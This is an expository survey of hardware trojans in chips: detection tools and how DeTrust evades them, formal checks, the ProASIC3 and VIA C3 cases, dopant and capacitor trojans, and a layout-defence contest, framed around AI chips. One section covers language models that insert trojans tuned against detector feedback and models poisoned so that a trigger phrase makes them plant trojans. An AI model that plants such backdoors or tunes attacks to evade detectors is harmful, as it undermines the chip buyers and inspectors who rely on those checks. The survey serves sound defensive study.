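Both tools examine the logic between one set of flip-flops and the next. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit between clock ticks. DeTrust splits a long trigger into small checks of at most four bits each and stores the results in flip-flops between them. An input to a four-bit check changes the output in about one case in eight, which is normal for trojan-free logic. To evade VeriTrust, DeTrust mixes part of the trigger with the chip's normal logic before storing the result. The stored signals then affect the logic's output during ordinary tests, so VeriTrust does not flag them as redundant.

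Zhang and colleagues inserted such trojans, each with fewer than 200 gates, into five circuits of between 10,369 and 143,172 gates. FANCI flagged none of them at the threshold its makers suggested. Raising the threshold enough to catch them made FANCI also flag between 31% and 44% of the harmless signals, too many for the list to save an inspector much work. The share was highest in the largest circuit.

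To test UCI and VeriTrust, they reworked ten known trojans and put them into OpenRISC, an open-source processor. They used five test programs while designing the trojans and held back another twelve for the evaluation. After all twelve had run, neither tool had flagged any of the trojans, and none of the trojans had gone off by accident. The attacker therefore did not need to know exactly which tests the company would run.

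Analysing the logic across several clock ticks at once could fix this, but the inspector does not know how many ticks the trigger spans, and the work grows exponentially with the number of ticks. In the worst case, the inspector has to check every state the chip can be in. Hicks and colleagues calculate that even a modest processor has at least 2<sup>655,872</sup> states.

Zhang and colleagues suggest concentrating on the most valuable parts of a chip, such as its encryption module, and on whatever can influence them. On an AI chip with a location check, that would mean the block with the signing key and any circuit that can lock the chip. This is a sensible use of limited effort, but it would miss a trojan in the arithmetic units that corrupts results.

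### What a formal proof can establish

Formal verification avoids the problem of rare triggers. An engineer states a property, and software tries to prove that it holds for every possible input at every clock tick. A typical property is that a certain pin's output never depends on a secret key. To check this, the software can compare two copies of the design that hold different keys and receive identical inputs. If it proves that the pin always carries the same value in both copies, the key cannot influence the pin. If the property is false, the software can return an example in which the copies differ, which would reveal the trigger. The method works as well for a 128-bit trigger as for a short one, provided that the software can finish the proof.

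The proof covers only the stated property, and the right property can be hard to state. For example, the simple property that the key never affects the output is false even for an honest chip with a location check, because the chip has to use the key to sign challenges. The engineer could instead require that the key affect the output only through signatures. But many signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature, and a chip that chose this number in a way an accomplice could predict would leak the key through signatures that look valid. Ruling this out requires another property, about how the chip generates random numbers. These properties also cover only the chip's logic, so they do not rule out a key leaking through radio signals or power draw.

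Fern (2016), in *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security*, studied trojans that never violate the specification because they change only behavior it leaves undefined. For example, the rules for a bus (the shared wiring that connects parts of a chip) may define what the data wires carry only while a "valid" signal is on. A trojan can use those wires while the signal is off to pass secrets from one part of the chip to another. Fern gives examples in buses, communication controllers and encryption blocks.

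Such a trojan needs no rare trigger. It is an exception to the view mentioned earlier that a trojan without a trigger is trivial to detect. It also undermines the assumption behind UCI, FANCI and VeriTrust that malicious logic is mostly idle. Fern searches for unspecified behaviour that could leak information, then uses formal methods to check whether it does. This covers some cases those tools miss, but the inspector still has to define what counts as a dangerous leak.

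If a specification fixed what every output must do in every situation, formally proving that the design matches it could in principle rule out extra functions in the design's logic. Fern considers it impossible to write such a specification for a modern chip with billions of transistors. Even a processor's official instruction set leaves some behaviour to the manufacturer. Sturton and colleagues point out that nobody can call a single AND gate malicious or benign without knowing what it is supposed to do, and the same applies to a whole chip.

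In 2014, Zhang and colleagues wrote that full verification was impractical for large circuits because it required too much computation and a trusted model to verify against might not exist. The missing model is the harder problem, because better software and faster computers do not provide one. A complete specification is more realistic for a small block that only performs the location check. A proof about that block would not show what the rest of the chip does, including whether other parts can reach the key by another route.

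### Equivalence checking from RTL to layout

Equivalence checking is a kind of formal verification that chip companies routinely use. To compare the RTL with the netlist, the software usually pairs the flip-flops in the two versions and proves that the logic feeding each pair computes the same function. The proof covers all inputs without trying them one by one. A separate check extracts the transistors and wires from the layout and compares them with the netlist.

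Together, these checks let an inspector concentrate on the RTL, which people can read much more easily than a list of millions of gates. If the RTL is clean and both comparisons succeed, neither a dishonest layout contractor nor a compromised synthesis tool has added any logic, with an exception described below. This depends on the checking software being trustworthy, so an inspector should get the checker and the synthesis tool from different vendors.

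The gap comes from "don't cares", places where the designer deliberately leaves a value unspecified in the RTL so that the synthesis tool can choose whichever value makes the circuit smallest. An equivalence checker normally accepts any choice, including one that leaks a secret. Fern examined trojans of this kind in an encryption processor. The designer can eliminate don't cares by specifying every value, but this takes some extra chip area.

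Equivalence checking cannot catch a trojan that is already in the RTL, so a foreign buyer would still need to inspect the RTL, which the vendor normally keeps secret.

Even an inspector with the RTL and a good tool may not be able to show that a suspicious circuit is deliberate. Hicks and colleagues note that accidental bugs are so common in complex designs that malice is hard to prove, so an attacker runs little risk of punishment.

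### Language models as attackers and inspectors

Since about 2023, researchers have also used language models to write and inspect hardware code. *CITADEL* (October 2026) uses a model to insert trojans, guided by the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of known types of security flaw. In *TrojanGYM* (2026), the model gets feedback from a detector, so it can adapt its trojans to what the detector catches. This automates the contest that Sturton, Zhang and their colleagues conducted by hand.

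An attacker with a copy of a detector could use the same approach. A clean result from a publicly available tool is therefore weak evidence that a capable attacker has not inserted a trojan, because that attacker would have run the tool first. However, a chip's circuits cannot change once it is in production, so an inspector with the archived RTL can later examine the same design with tools that did not exist when the attacker finished.

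If someone tampers with the training data of a language model that writes hardware code, the model may insert a trojan whenever a request contains a certain phrase. A company using the model would then have a trojan in its RTL that no employee wrote, and equivalence checking would not detect it. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) proposes a defence that works while the model writes code and requires no retraining. It remained effective when 1% to 10% of the data was poisoned, on models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The defence assumes that attackers will hide the phrase in parts of the request that do not describe what the circuit should do. The researchers leave attackers who put it in the functional requirements to future work.

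*VeriChat* (July 2026) is a conversational assistant for engineers who check hardware security. In its main demonstration, a user who knows nothing about a block of encryption circuitry from an outside supplier finds a trojan in it by asking the assistant questions. The trojan leaks the secret key through a status light when it receives three particular bytes in a row. The researchers judged VeriChat's answers more specific and better supported than those of ChatGPT-5, a 2025 model.

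This is a useful demonstration of how a non-specialist might work, but it is not a hard test. Three bytes have about 16.8 million possible values, so a long run of random data would probably set off the trigger. The trojan also uses none of DeTrust's methods of disguise. Finding one planted trojan does not show how many others the assistant would miss, or how often it would wrongly flag a clean block.

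Other recent work is closer to the situation of an inspector without the RTL. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (September 2026) tries to detect and locate trojans in a netlist when they were inserted in the RTL, without a clean chip for comparison. That would suit an inspector who had recovered a netlist by taking a chip apart. *COVERT* (January 2026) deals with off-the-shelf processors. It tries to set off hidden triggers by provoking events inside the processor, such as cache misses. This could expose a trigger that depends on an unusual combination of such events, but it would be very unlikely to hit upon a secret 128-bit value.

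## 2012 to 2018: Hidden functions found or alleged in commercial hardware

Researchers built nearly all the trojans discussed so far, either to demonstrate an attack or to test a detection tool. There is much less public evidence about commercial products, and between 2012 and 2018 most of it came from three cases: a secret key in a chip sold to the military, a hidden mode in a processor, and a press report of spy chips on server boards.

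### The secret key in the ProASIC3

*Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) examined the ProASIC3, an FPGA used in weapons, aircraft and nuclear power plants. It came from the American company Actel, by then part of Microsemi. Customers load a configuration file onto the chip that is often valuable or secret, and Actel advertised that nobody could read the file back out because the chip had no circuitry for doing so.

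Skorobogatov and Woods used JTAG, a standard port through which manufacturers test chips. Actel did not publish the port's commands, but its free design software produced programming files that contained many of them. They learned those commands, then tried all the others and measured the length of the register each one connected to. A command that does nothing connects to a one-bit register, so a longer register suggested a hidden function.

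One hidden command asked for a 128-bit key. The chip's power draw changed slightly when part of a guess was right, so the researchers could recover the key in pieces instead of guessing it all at once. With an ordinary oscilloscope, at least 32 bits in a row had to match before the change became visible. At about 15 seconds per attempt, the search would have taken some 2,000 years. Their own, more sensitive sensor reduced this to about a day. Power measurements can therefore uncover a secret value that random testing would never find, although here the researchers already knew which command checked it.

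The key let them read the configuration file, rewrite protected memory and change registers that were otherwise fixed. With the key and other hidden registers, they also recovered a configuration from a chip that its owner had erased. They found the same backdoor in Actel's other products of this type. The backdoor is part of the silicon, so no update can remove it.

Microsemi replied that there was "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security". According to SecurityWeek, the company could neither confirm nor deny the attack because it had not seen the researchers' equipment. eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries* reported the company's claim that its internal test facility was disabled in shipped chips and could be opened only with the customer's own passcode. The researchers responded in Computerwoche's *Microsemi denies existence of backdoor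 in its chips* that Actel had not told customers to program a special fuse to get this protection, and that their technique could recover the passcode within hours anyway.

Blogs had meanwhile reported that China planted the backdoor. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denies ever claiming this and adds that Microsemi later confirmed the function was its factory test interface. However, the same page reproduces a letter to governments about an American chip "manufactured in China" with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer", so the misreading is understandable.

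The chip's designer, Actel, seems to have inserted the hidden function. Skorobogatov and Woods found traces of it in Actel's own design software, which a foundry does not write, and Microsemi's confirmation also supports this conclusion. *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (Sahu, 2024) considers it unclear whether the manufacturer or someone else in the supply chain inserted the function, which seems too cautious.

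The function was deliberate, but nobody has shown that it was malicious. Skorobogatov and Woods call it a backdoor because it gave access to data that customers believed nobody could reach, and it fits that definition whatever Actel intended. Woods worked for Quo Vadis Labs, which owns the patented sensor technique and stood to gain from an alarming result, but Microsemi's confirmation supports the central finding.

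Skorobogatov and Woods also note that most chip manufacturers include undocumented functions for testing and debugging. If AI chips have them too, the claim that a chip "contains only" its declared governance logic is probably false when taken literally, unless the vendor also declares these functions. They could matter as much as the governance logic, because a test command that can rewrite protected memory might also be able to access the signing key for a location check.

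### The hidden mode in VIA's C3 processor

*GOD MODE unlocked* (Domas, 2018), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, showed how an ordinary program could gain operating-system privileges on the C3, a processor that VIA sold for cash machines, industrial equipment and PCs.

Christopher Domas could not find a developer manual and started from patents. These suggested that one bit in a configuration register might enable a new instruction, which would hand control to a second, hidden instruction set. Checking every possible instruction for each bit was out of the question. There are up to 1.3 × 10<sup>36</sup> of them, which would take about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> years at a billion per second. Domas narrowed the search in four steps:

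1. **Find the registers.** Reading an address that has no register causes an error. Trying every address revealed 1,300 registers.
2. **Time each read.** Registers with related functions take about the same time to read. Only 43 registers stood out as unique, with 2,752 bits between them.
3. **Switch the bits one at a time.** Many of them froze the machine, so a second computer watched it and cut the power when necessary. After a week and hundreds of automatic restarts, Domas knew which bits were safe to change.
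4. **Look for new instructions.** With all the safe bits on, a search tool called sandsifter, which covers the instruction set in about a day, found exactly one.

It took another hour to find the ordinary-looking instruction that carries hidden commands to the second instruction set. To work out what those commands did, seven machines spent three weeks running random ones and recording the state of the processor before and after, which produced 2.3 million comparisons. Domas used these to assemble a short program that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

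The main objection is that VIA had already documented the feature. A reader of Hackaday's *Unlocking God Mode on x86 Processors* (2019) pointed to the processor's datasheet and said that this was "not even an exploit". The objection is largely right. In an appendix to the datasheet, VIA (2004) named the same register, bit and instruction that Domas found, and stated that the alternate instructions could bypass privilege checks. VIA intended them for "testing, debug, and special application usage".

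But VIA did not publish the alternate instructions, and told customers to contact the company if they had a justified need for them. The datasheet lists the bit as off by default, with a warning that actual settings might differ between versions of the processor. Only the operating system can turn the bit on, so ordinary programs should not have been able to use the feature, but Domas found the bit already on in some machines.

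In *hardware backdoors in x86 CPUs*, the notes that accompany the project's code, Domas calls the backdoor "rosenbridge" and says that VIA probably created the feature in good faith and left it on by accident. Only the C3 is thought to have it. It is best described as a documented debug feature, put there by the designer, with an unsafe setting. A buyer who had read the datasheet closely would have known about the feature but would still have had to test each machine to find out whether it was on. The same would apply to a declared lock on an AI chip, because the declaration does not show how the vendor has set it.

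### The report about Supermicro's boards

In October 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had added chips the size of a grain of rice to server motherboards from Supermicro, a Californian company. According to Fortune (2018), the report alleged that the chips could alter a server's operating system to let spies control it remotely, and that Apple and Amazon had both discovered them in 2015. Bloomberg said that 17 sources had confirmed the story and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, according to Tech Monitor (2018).

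According to the story, agents added a separate component to a circuit board during assembly, without changing the circuits of any existing chip. Even if this is true, the component would not be a hardware trojan in the sense used here, and no foundry would have needed to take part.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story. iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018) quotes a letter to Congress in which Apple's head of information security wrote that the company's tools constantly scanned for this kind of outbound traffic and that "nothing was ever found". The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. DCD reported that Nardello & Co, an investigations firm hired by Supermicro, tested the company's boards and found no malicious hardware.

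None of these denials is conclusive. Supermicro paid for its own investigation, and a government might keep quiet about a counter-espionage case. Bloomberg made a similar argument in 2021. *The Long Hack* (Tsai, 2021) quotes Bloomberg's reporters as writing that US officials had investigated, monitored and "tried to manage" repeated Chinese manipulation of Supermicro's products. Supermicro (2021) responded that the US government had never contacted it about any such investigation. It also quoted the National Security Agency as saying it could not confirm that the events in Bloomberg's new article had ever occurred.

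The lack of a specimen is stronger evidence against the story. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, argued that if someone had put malicious chips on boards in large numbers, a photograph would already have appeared. Bloomberg reported that dozens of companies had affected boards, and anyone who opens a server and knows where to look can see an added component. More than eight years later, nobody appears to have published a photograph of such a chip.

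Schneier also thought there were easier and less obvious ways to get into such equipment, and later findings support this. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported in August 2026 that researchers had found more than a dozen flaws in the controllers used to manage servers remotely. The flaws affected products from several manufacturers, including Supermicro, and about 86,000 of these controllers were reachable from the internet. An attacker who can use such a flaw does not need to bribe or infiltrate a factory. The Supermicro allegation remains unproven, and the available evidence is mostly against it.

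### Later cases, up to December 2026

Sahu's May 2024 survey found "a striking lack of publicly confirmed real-world instances" of hardware backdoors and discussed the ProASIC3 and Supermicro cases as the two publicly reported examples. As of December 2026, there still appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a foundry inserting a trojan into a commercial chip. China's 2025 allegation about Nvidia's H20 AI chip concerned the designer rather than the foundry.

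However, confirmed implants have appeared outside the chip. In October 2026 Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, announced that thieves had used a hardware backdoor in some of its devices to steal about $102 million. *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* (Zetter, 2026) traces the compromised devices to an authorised reseller in Malaysia, reports that others with implants had been sold in Germany, and includes a photograph of one implant. The hardware specialist Joe Grand says he also found implants in two devices from Ledger's competitor Trezor (Zetter, 2026, *Trezor Wallets Also Compromised with Implants*). Trezor says it has no evidence that anyone compromised its devices.

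These cases weaken the general claim that attackers don't bother with hardware. They also meet the standard Schneier applied to the Supermicro story, since a photograph came out within days of Ledger's announcement. AI chips also pass through resellers, so buyers should inspect the board as well as the chip.

### What so thin a record can show

Researchers demonstrated two of the hidden functions alleged in this period, and chip designers, not foundries, had added both. The researchers found them by probing how ordinary purchased hardware behaved, without photographing the silicon, and needed no RTL, layout or golden reference. A foreign buyer of AI chips could do similar work without the vendor's permission.

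Researchers found hidden functions added by designers partly because their methods were suited to finding them. They followed clues that the designers had left, such as Actel's programming files and the patents that Domas read. A trojan from a foundry would leave no trace in the designer's software or documents, and it need not respond to any command on a test port, so these findings do not show that foundries are safe.

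Sahu gives several other reasons why confirmed cases might be rare. A good trojan is hard to find, companies are reluctant to disclose one, and an attacker can disguise it as an accidental flaw. A disguised trojan could already be on a public list of bugs. Sahu also suggests that attackers may find trojans too risky and expensive to use widely, which would make trojans themselves rare.

How much the lack of known cases can prove depends on how likely a trojan is to be exposed. Suppose *N* chip designs contain a foundry trojan and each has an independent chance *d* of public exposure. The chance that none is exposed is (1 − *d*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If *d* is 10%, this falls below 5% at about 30 designs, so the lack of known cases would be good evidence that there are fewer than that. If *d* is 1%, the number rises to about 300, and if *d* is 0.1%, to about 3,000.

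Nobody knows *d*, but the C3 case suggests it could be low. VIA had described the chip's hidden mode in a datasheet by 2004, but Domas did not publicise it as a backdoor until 2018. A secret trojan would presumably be harder to find than a documented feature.

The lack of confirmed cases is therefore some evidence against widespread tampering by foundries, especially careless tampering. It is very weak evidence against the attacker Wilt and colleagues had in mind, who alters only the one design that matters. If exactly one such trojan existed and had a 1% chance of being exposed, there would be a 99% chance that the public record would look as it does now.

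## 2013 to 2025: Trojans built from dopants and capacitors

Nobody has publicly confirmed a trojan added by a foundry, but researchers have shown how little a foundry would have to change. Most published trojans consist of extra logic gates, but two research groups described trojans that work below the level of gates. The first, from 2013, alters the material of existing transistors. The second, from 2016, counts events with a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge.

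### Transistors with the wrong doping

Pure silicon conducts electricity poorly, so manufacturers dope it by adding small amounts of other elements to selected areas. Dopants that supply free electrons make n-type silicon, and dopants that leave gaps for electrons to move into make p-type silicon. Where the two types meet, current flows easily in only one direction, and transistors depend on such junctions.

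*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that changing a gate's dopants can make it ignore its input. The paper's simplest example is an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. An inverter has two transistors, and the input switches one on and the other off. One transistor, when on, connects the output to the supply voltage (a 1), and the other connects it to ground (a 0).

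The transistor on the supply side has two p-type regions inside a larger n-type area called a well, which is permanently connected to the supply voltage. Normally, junctions keep the p-type regions electrically separate from the well. If those regions are n-type instead, nothing separates them from the well, so the output has a direct path to the supply. A similar change at one contact of the other transistor cuts its path to ground. The output is then 1 whatever the input is. Mirroring these changes makes the output always 0.

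The altered inverter has the same metal wiring and transistor outlines as the original design. Only the masks that control where each dopant goes are different. Companies already sell a similar technique for hiding proprietary circuits from competitors, which Becker and colleagues take as evidence that a foundry could make these changes in practice.

### A random-number generator with 32 unknown bits

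A gate with a fixed output usually causes errors that an ordinary defect test would find. Becker and colleagues therefore looked for a circuit in which fixed outputs would do harm without causing visible errors. They chose a random-number generator and worked with their own design, derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. They did not manufacture it or find anything wrong with Intel's chips.

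The last stage of the generator stores two 128-bit numbers, a key *K* and a counter *c*, and regularly refreshes both with randomness from a physical source. To produce an output *r*, it adds 1 to the counter and encrypts the result with AES, a standard cipher:

*r* = AES<sub>*K*</sub>(*c*)

Someone who knows neither *K* nor *c* has a 1 in 2<sup>128</sup> chance of guessing the output. The trojan fixes every bit of *K* and all but *n* bits of *c* at values the attacker has chosen, which leaves the attacker only 2<sup>*n*</sup> possibilities to check. If *n* is 32, that is about 4.3 billion, which a computer could check in a little over four seconds at a billion per second. With *n* at 32, the trojan alters 224 of the 256 flip-flops that hold *K* and *c*, changing four of the 32 transistors in each altered flip-flop.

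The altered generator passed every test in a NIST statistical suite with *n* set to 32. AES scrambles its input so thoroughly that the outputs look random to anyone who does not know the fixed values, even when the inputs differ in only a few bits.

The trojan also passes the generator's built-in self-test, which runs each time the chip powers on. The self-test feeds in a known sequence, reduces the last four outputs to a 32-bit checksum and compares the result with a stored value. About one in 4.3 billion choices of fixed values gives the right checksum, and an attacker can find such a choice by simulation. The self-test still catches ordinary defects, so its results do not arouse suspicion.

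Comparing all 512 bits of output, instead of a short checksum, would make that search hopeless. An attacker could then tamper with the self-test, but a test that never reported a defect might look suspicious. Intel had deliberately left out the usual test ports around the generator because someone could use them to undermine its security, so an inspector has only the self-test.

This trojan has no trigger and is active from the moment the chip leaves the factory. Always-active trojans are usually easy to detect, but this one is not, because nobody knows what a random-number generator's next output should be. On an AI chip with a location check, a weakened generator could produce predictable numbers, which would leak the signing key.

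Yang and colleagues point out that dopant changes can only modify existing circuits, which makes a sophisticated trigger hard to build. They describe 2014 work by Kumar and colleagues that partly solves this with a gate that misbehaves only when the supply voltage dips. The attacker needs access to the device's power supply to use it. A foreign government running AI chips in its own data centre would not give an outsider that access.

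In a second example, Becker and colleagues left every output correct and changed only how much power two gates use. The gates belong to an encryption circuit designed to keep its power use from revealing the key. For one combination of inputs, the altered part used about 120 femtojoules per operation, up from about 67 in the original. In simulation, an attacker who knew which combination to look for could recover the key from power measurements. The change did not help when the researchers tried common power attacks without that knowledge. No test of the chip's outputs could find this trojan, but the attacker has to get close enough to measure the chip's power use.

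### Dopants under an electron microscope

Becker and colleagues argued that their trojans would go undetected under a microscope, because photographs of an opened chip reliably show metal and transistor outlines but usually not dopants. Inspectors then could not confirm that any chip was clean, which would also undermine side-channel fingerprinting, because it needs a chip known to be clean as a golden reference. However, the researchers did not photograph an altered chip to test this.

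In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues tested the assumption that dopants are invisible and found that they can be visible. The assumption had seemed plausible because dopants are sparse, with about one atom for every 242 of silicon. The team removed a chip's wiring down to the contacts, the small metal plugs that connect the wires to the silicon, and photographed the contacts with a scanning electron microscope (SEM).

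A scanning electron microscope (SEM) fires electrons at a surface and measures how many come off. At a suitable beam energy, more electrons leave the surface than arrive, so the surface becomes positively charged and pulls some of the escaping electrons back, which darkens the image at that point. A contact that can draw replacement electrons from the silicon below stays brighter. How easily it can draw them depends on the dopant under the contact and the type of well around it, because the junctions block some of the paths. Engineers already used this effect, called passive voltage contrast, to find faults in chips.

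Sugawara and colleagues could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and well in the SEM images, while an optical microscope showed hardly any difference. Their test chip contained cells whose function depended on their doping, a technique for preventing reverse engineering, rather than Becker's trojan. The cells are a fair substitute because they work on the same principle, and the SEM has to distinguish the same four combinations.

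The inspection takes more work than photographing the wiring. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that 77 images would cover a small AES circuit of about 15,000 gates at a magnification of 1,500. Telling all four combinations apart requires up to four times that magnification, and so up to 16 times as many images, or about 1,200. At that magnification, an 800-square-millimetre AI processor would need about 2.6 million images.

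Even that is probably too low for an AI chip. The test chip was made at the 180 nm node, and modern contacts are far smaller, so an inspector would need higher magnification. The experiment refutes the claim that dopant trojans are invisible in principle, but it does not show that anyone can check an entire modern processor for them. Searching only the random-number generator and the block with the signing key would be more realistic.

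Sugawara and colleagues also noted that being able to read dopants helps buyers look for trojans but also helps competitors copy a company's designs. An AI chip vendor that used dopants to disguise its circuits, even if only to protect its designs from competitors, would make a foreign inspector's work harder.

### A capacitor that counts

A2, a 2016 trojan by Yang and colleagues, gives an ordinary program operating-system privileges. Unlike most dopant trojans, it has a trigger that almost never fires by accident. The trigger counts rare events by storing charge on a capacitor, which avoids the many flip-flops and gates a digital counter would need.

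The trigger taps one of the processor's wires, which normally changes value very rarely. Each time the wire toggles from 0 to 1 and back, a small capacitor *C*<sub>unit</sub> charges to the supply voltage *V*<sub>DD</sub> and then shares its charge with a larger one, *C*<sub>main</sub>. If the larger capacitor was at voltage *V*<sub>0</sub>, the total charge before sharing is *C*<sub>unit</sub>*V*<sub>DD</sub> + *C*<sub>main</sub>*V*<sub>0</sub>. Afterwards both capacitors have the same voltage, so the larger one has risen by:

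Δ*V* = *C*<sub>unit</sub>(*V*<sub>DD</sub> − *V*<sub>0</sub>) / (*C*<sub>unit</sub> + *C*<sub>main</sub>)

Each toggle closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap between the larger capacitor's voltage and the supply voltage. Suppose the larger capacitor is nine times the size of the smaller one, which makes the fraction a tenth, and the trigger fires at half the supply voltage. Without leakage, the voltage after *k* toggles is 1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup> of the supply. It reaches 46.9% after six toggles and 52.2% after seven, so the seventh toggle sets off the trojan.

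Real capacitors this small leak quickly, and the trigger depends on it. The table shows the same example with different amounts of leakage between one toggle and the next:

| Toggles | No leakage | 5% leaks between toggles | 20% leaks between toggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 25.9% | 22.4% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 37.5% | 28.8% |
| 7 | 52.2% | 45.9% | 32.1% |
| 9 | 61.3% | 52.1% | 33.9% |
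| Upper limit | 100% | 69.0% | 35.7% |

The trigger needs nine toggles with 5% leakage, but with 20% leakage the voltage never gets past about 36%, however long the toggling continues. More charge leaks away when the toggles are further apart, so the wire has to toggle many times in quick succession. Occasional toggles during normal operation have no lasting effect, because the charge drains away and the trigger resets when the wire stops toggling.

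When the trigger fires, a second small gate forces the stored privilege bit to 1. The tapped wire in the main version signals that a program has tried to divide by zero. Ordinary programs rarely do this many times in a row, but an attacker's program can do it on purpose without any special privileges. A second version taps two wires and fires only if both have been switching frequently, which makes accidental triggering even less likely.

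### What the test chips did

Ordinary design software could not fully test A2. Digital simulation treats each wire as either 0 or 1, so it cannot represent a partly charged capacitor. Analog simulation can, but it is too slow to run a whole processor for thousands of clock cycles. Yang and colleagues therefore had chips made at the 65 nm node, each with a small open-source processor that contained both versions of the trojan.

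The researchers tested ten chips at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and both versions worked on every chip at every temperature. They also ran five ordinary benchmark programs at all six temperatures, and none set off either trigger. They chose the programs to exercise different parts of the processor, but five is a small sample of what it might run.

The team measured the trigger directly on separate copies outside the processor. When the input toggled 120 million times a second, the faster type of trigger needed an average of 7.4 toggles to fire, close to the example above. At about 11 million toggles a second, it needed 11.6, and on two of the ten chips it did not fire. It stayed active for about a microsecond after the toggling stopped.

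The trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area. That size alone would not rule out detection by power fingerprinting, since Agrawal and colleagues reported finding trojans of 0.01% in simulation. But the trigger measured 6.4 by 2 micrometres on a chip of 2.1 square millimetres, which is about 0.0006%. It fit into a single custom cell about as wide as eight of the smallest NAND gates. A digital circuit that Yang and colleagues built to do the same job needed 91 cells and about 30 times the area.

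Its other side effects were similarly small. In simulation, the faster trigger used at most half a microwatt, while the processor used 16 to 24 milliwatts when running programs. The tap delayed the signal on its wire by 1.2 picoseconds on average, which is 0.03% of a four-nanosecond clock cycle and much less than the normal variation between chips.

### Ways to detect a capacitor trigger

Yang and colleagues expected photographs to be of little use too, because the extra gate looks almost identical to the thousands around it. That seems too pessimistic if the inspector has a trusted layout, because A2 adds a cell and some wires that are not in it. Becker and colleagues considered such additions easy to find by comparing photographs with the design. An inspector without a layout would have a much harder time, since nothing marks the cell as an addition.

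Another option is to build a detector into the chip. Existing on-chip sensors look for unusual delays, heat or power use, which A2 barely affects. Yang and colleagues instead recommended trusted circuits that monitor the chip for behaviour its specification forbids. Such a circuit could raise an alarm if the privilege bit changed without an instruction that was permitted to change it. This would detect the effect of A2 whatever its trigger looked like, but would miss a payload that altered something the circuit did not monitor.

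A detector could also look for the rapid toggling that charges the capacitor, but it would have to know which wires to watch. In one benchmark program, about 3% of the processor's wires had almost no activity, and an attacker could choose among those that a program can control. The toggling speed to look for also depends on the trigger's design. A version with thicker insulation leaks less charge, and it fired after an average of 13.5 toggles at 1.9 million per second. That took about seven microseconds, compared with about 60 nanoseconds for the faster trigger. A detector sensitive enough to catch slow triggers on many wires would probably raise false alarms during normal operation.

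Leakage increases with temperature, so the trigger needs more and faster toggles when the chip is hot. Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could exploit such variation to make a trojan that works only in the cold, or only on some of the chips in a batch. A laboratory that tested a few chips at room temperature could then miss the trojan even if it ran the right sequence of instructions. However, the trojan would also be less reliable for the attacker.

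Formal verification could in principle cover capacitor triggers if the model included charge. An engineer would add a variable for each suspicious capacitor's voltage, which rises with every toggle according to the formula above and falls over time. The software could then check whether any program can raise the voltage past the threshold. The model would have to allow for the full range of temperatures and manufacturing differences, because both affect leakage.

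However, such a model can only analyse a capacitor that appears in the file it is given. It could find a trigger that a layout contractor added before the design went to the foundry. A trigger added by the foundry itself would not be in the designer's files, so an inspector would first have to recover the circuit from the finished chip.

The foundry that might insert the trojan also manufactures any on-chip detector, and Becker and colleagues note that an attacker can modify detection circuits too.

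### Filling the empty space

A2 needs unused space in the chip's layout. Standard cells typically occupy only about 60% to 70% of the area because the wires need room, and a foundry can remove the filler cells from the rest without affecting the chip's function. Even the 80% full layout that Yang and colleagues used left plenty of space.

One response, called built-in self-authentication (BISA), is to fill every gap in the layout with working logic that tests itself. If the foundry replaces any of this logic, a test after manufacture should fail. Yang and colleagues object that the tests would have to cover all of the added logic, and that none of it could be redundant, because an attacker might replace redundant parts unnoticed. Full layouts are also harder to wire, which can make a chip slower or impossible to complete.

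Split manufacturing, which withholds some of the wiring from the untrusted foundry, does not fully protect against A2 either. The foundry still makes the flip-flop that A2 attacks, and researchers cited by Yang and colleagues had reconstructed up to 96% of missing wires by using what they knew about how layout software works. Withholding everything above the lowest metal layer might stop A2, but Yang and colleagues knew of no manufactured chip that showed this was practical.

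### The contest over 7 nm layouts

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested how well full layouts resist foundry trojans. Four blue teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to protect six encryption circuits, and a red team of three attackers then tried to add trojans to the results. Fourteen blue teams had registered, but only these four produced valid layouts for all six circuits in the qualifying round. The organisers estimated that the defenders spent 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080.

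The contest used a freely available academic version of a 7 nm process and circuits of about 10,000 to 264,000 cells. Defenders had to preserve each circuit's function, meet its timing limits and follow the rules that make a layout manufacturable. They could not use filler cells, since an attacker could delete them. Instead, they shrank the chip, added working logic and moved cells to break up the gaps.

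The red team prepared 36 trojans, six for each circuit, to leak secrets, corrupt data or waste power. They were digital, made of ordinary cells, and each added less than 0.5% to its circuit's cell count. The organisers still used A2 to decide which gaps were exploitable, counting those with at least 20 adjoining free cell sites, about what an advanced version of A2 requires.

By that measure, the winning team of defenders removed every exploitable gap from a circuit that had started out only 53% full. But smaller gaps remained, and the attackers still added a trojan to that layout without breaking a manufacturing rule. Software for late design changes could shrink or move some of the defenders' cells, which created room that a count of empty sites had missed.

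With its most aggressive settings, the red team got every trojan into every team's layouts. Most of these attempts caused timing errors or broke manufacturing rules, which a real attacker would have to fix before production. After the contest, the red team improved its methods and tried again on the layouts of the top three blue teams, with 36 trojans for each:

| Result over 108 attempts | Methods used in the contest | Improved methods |
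|---|---|---|
| No violations, without repairs by hand | 1 | 18 |
| No violations, including estimated repairs by hand | About 45% | About 84% |

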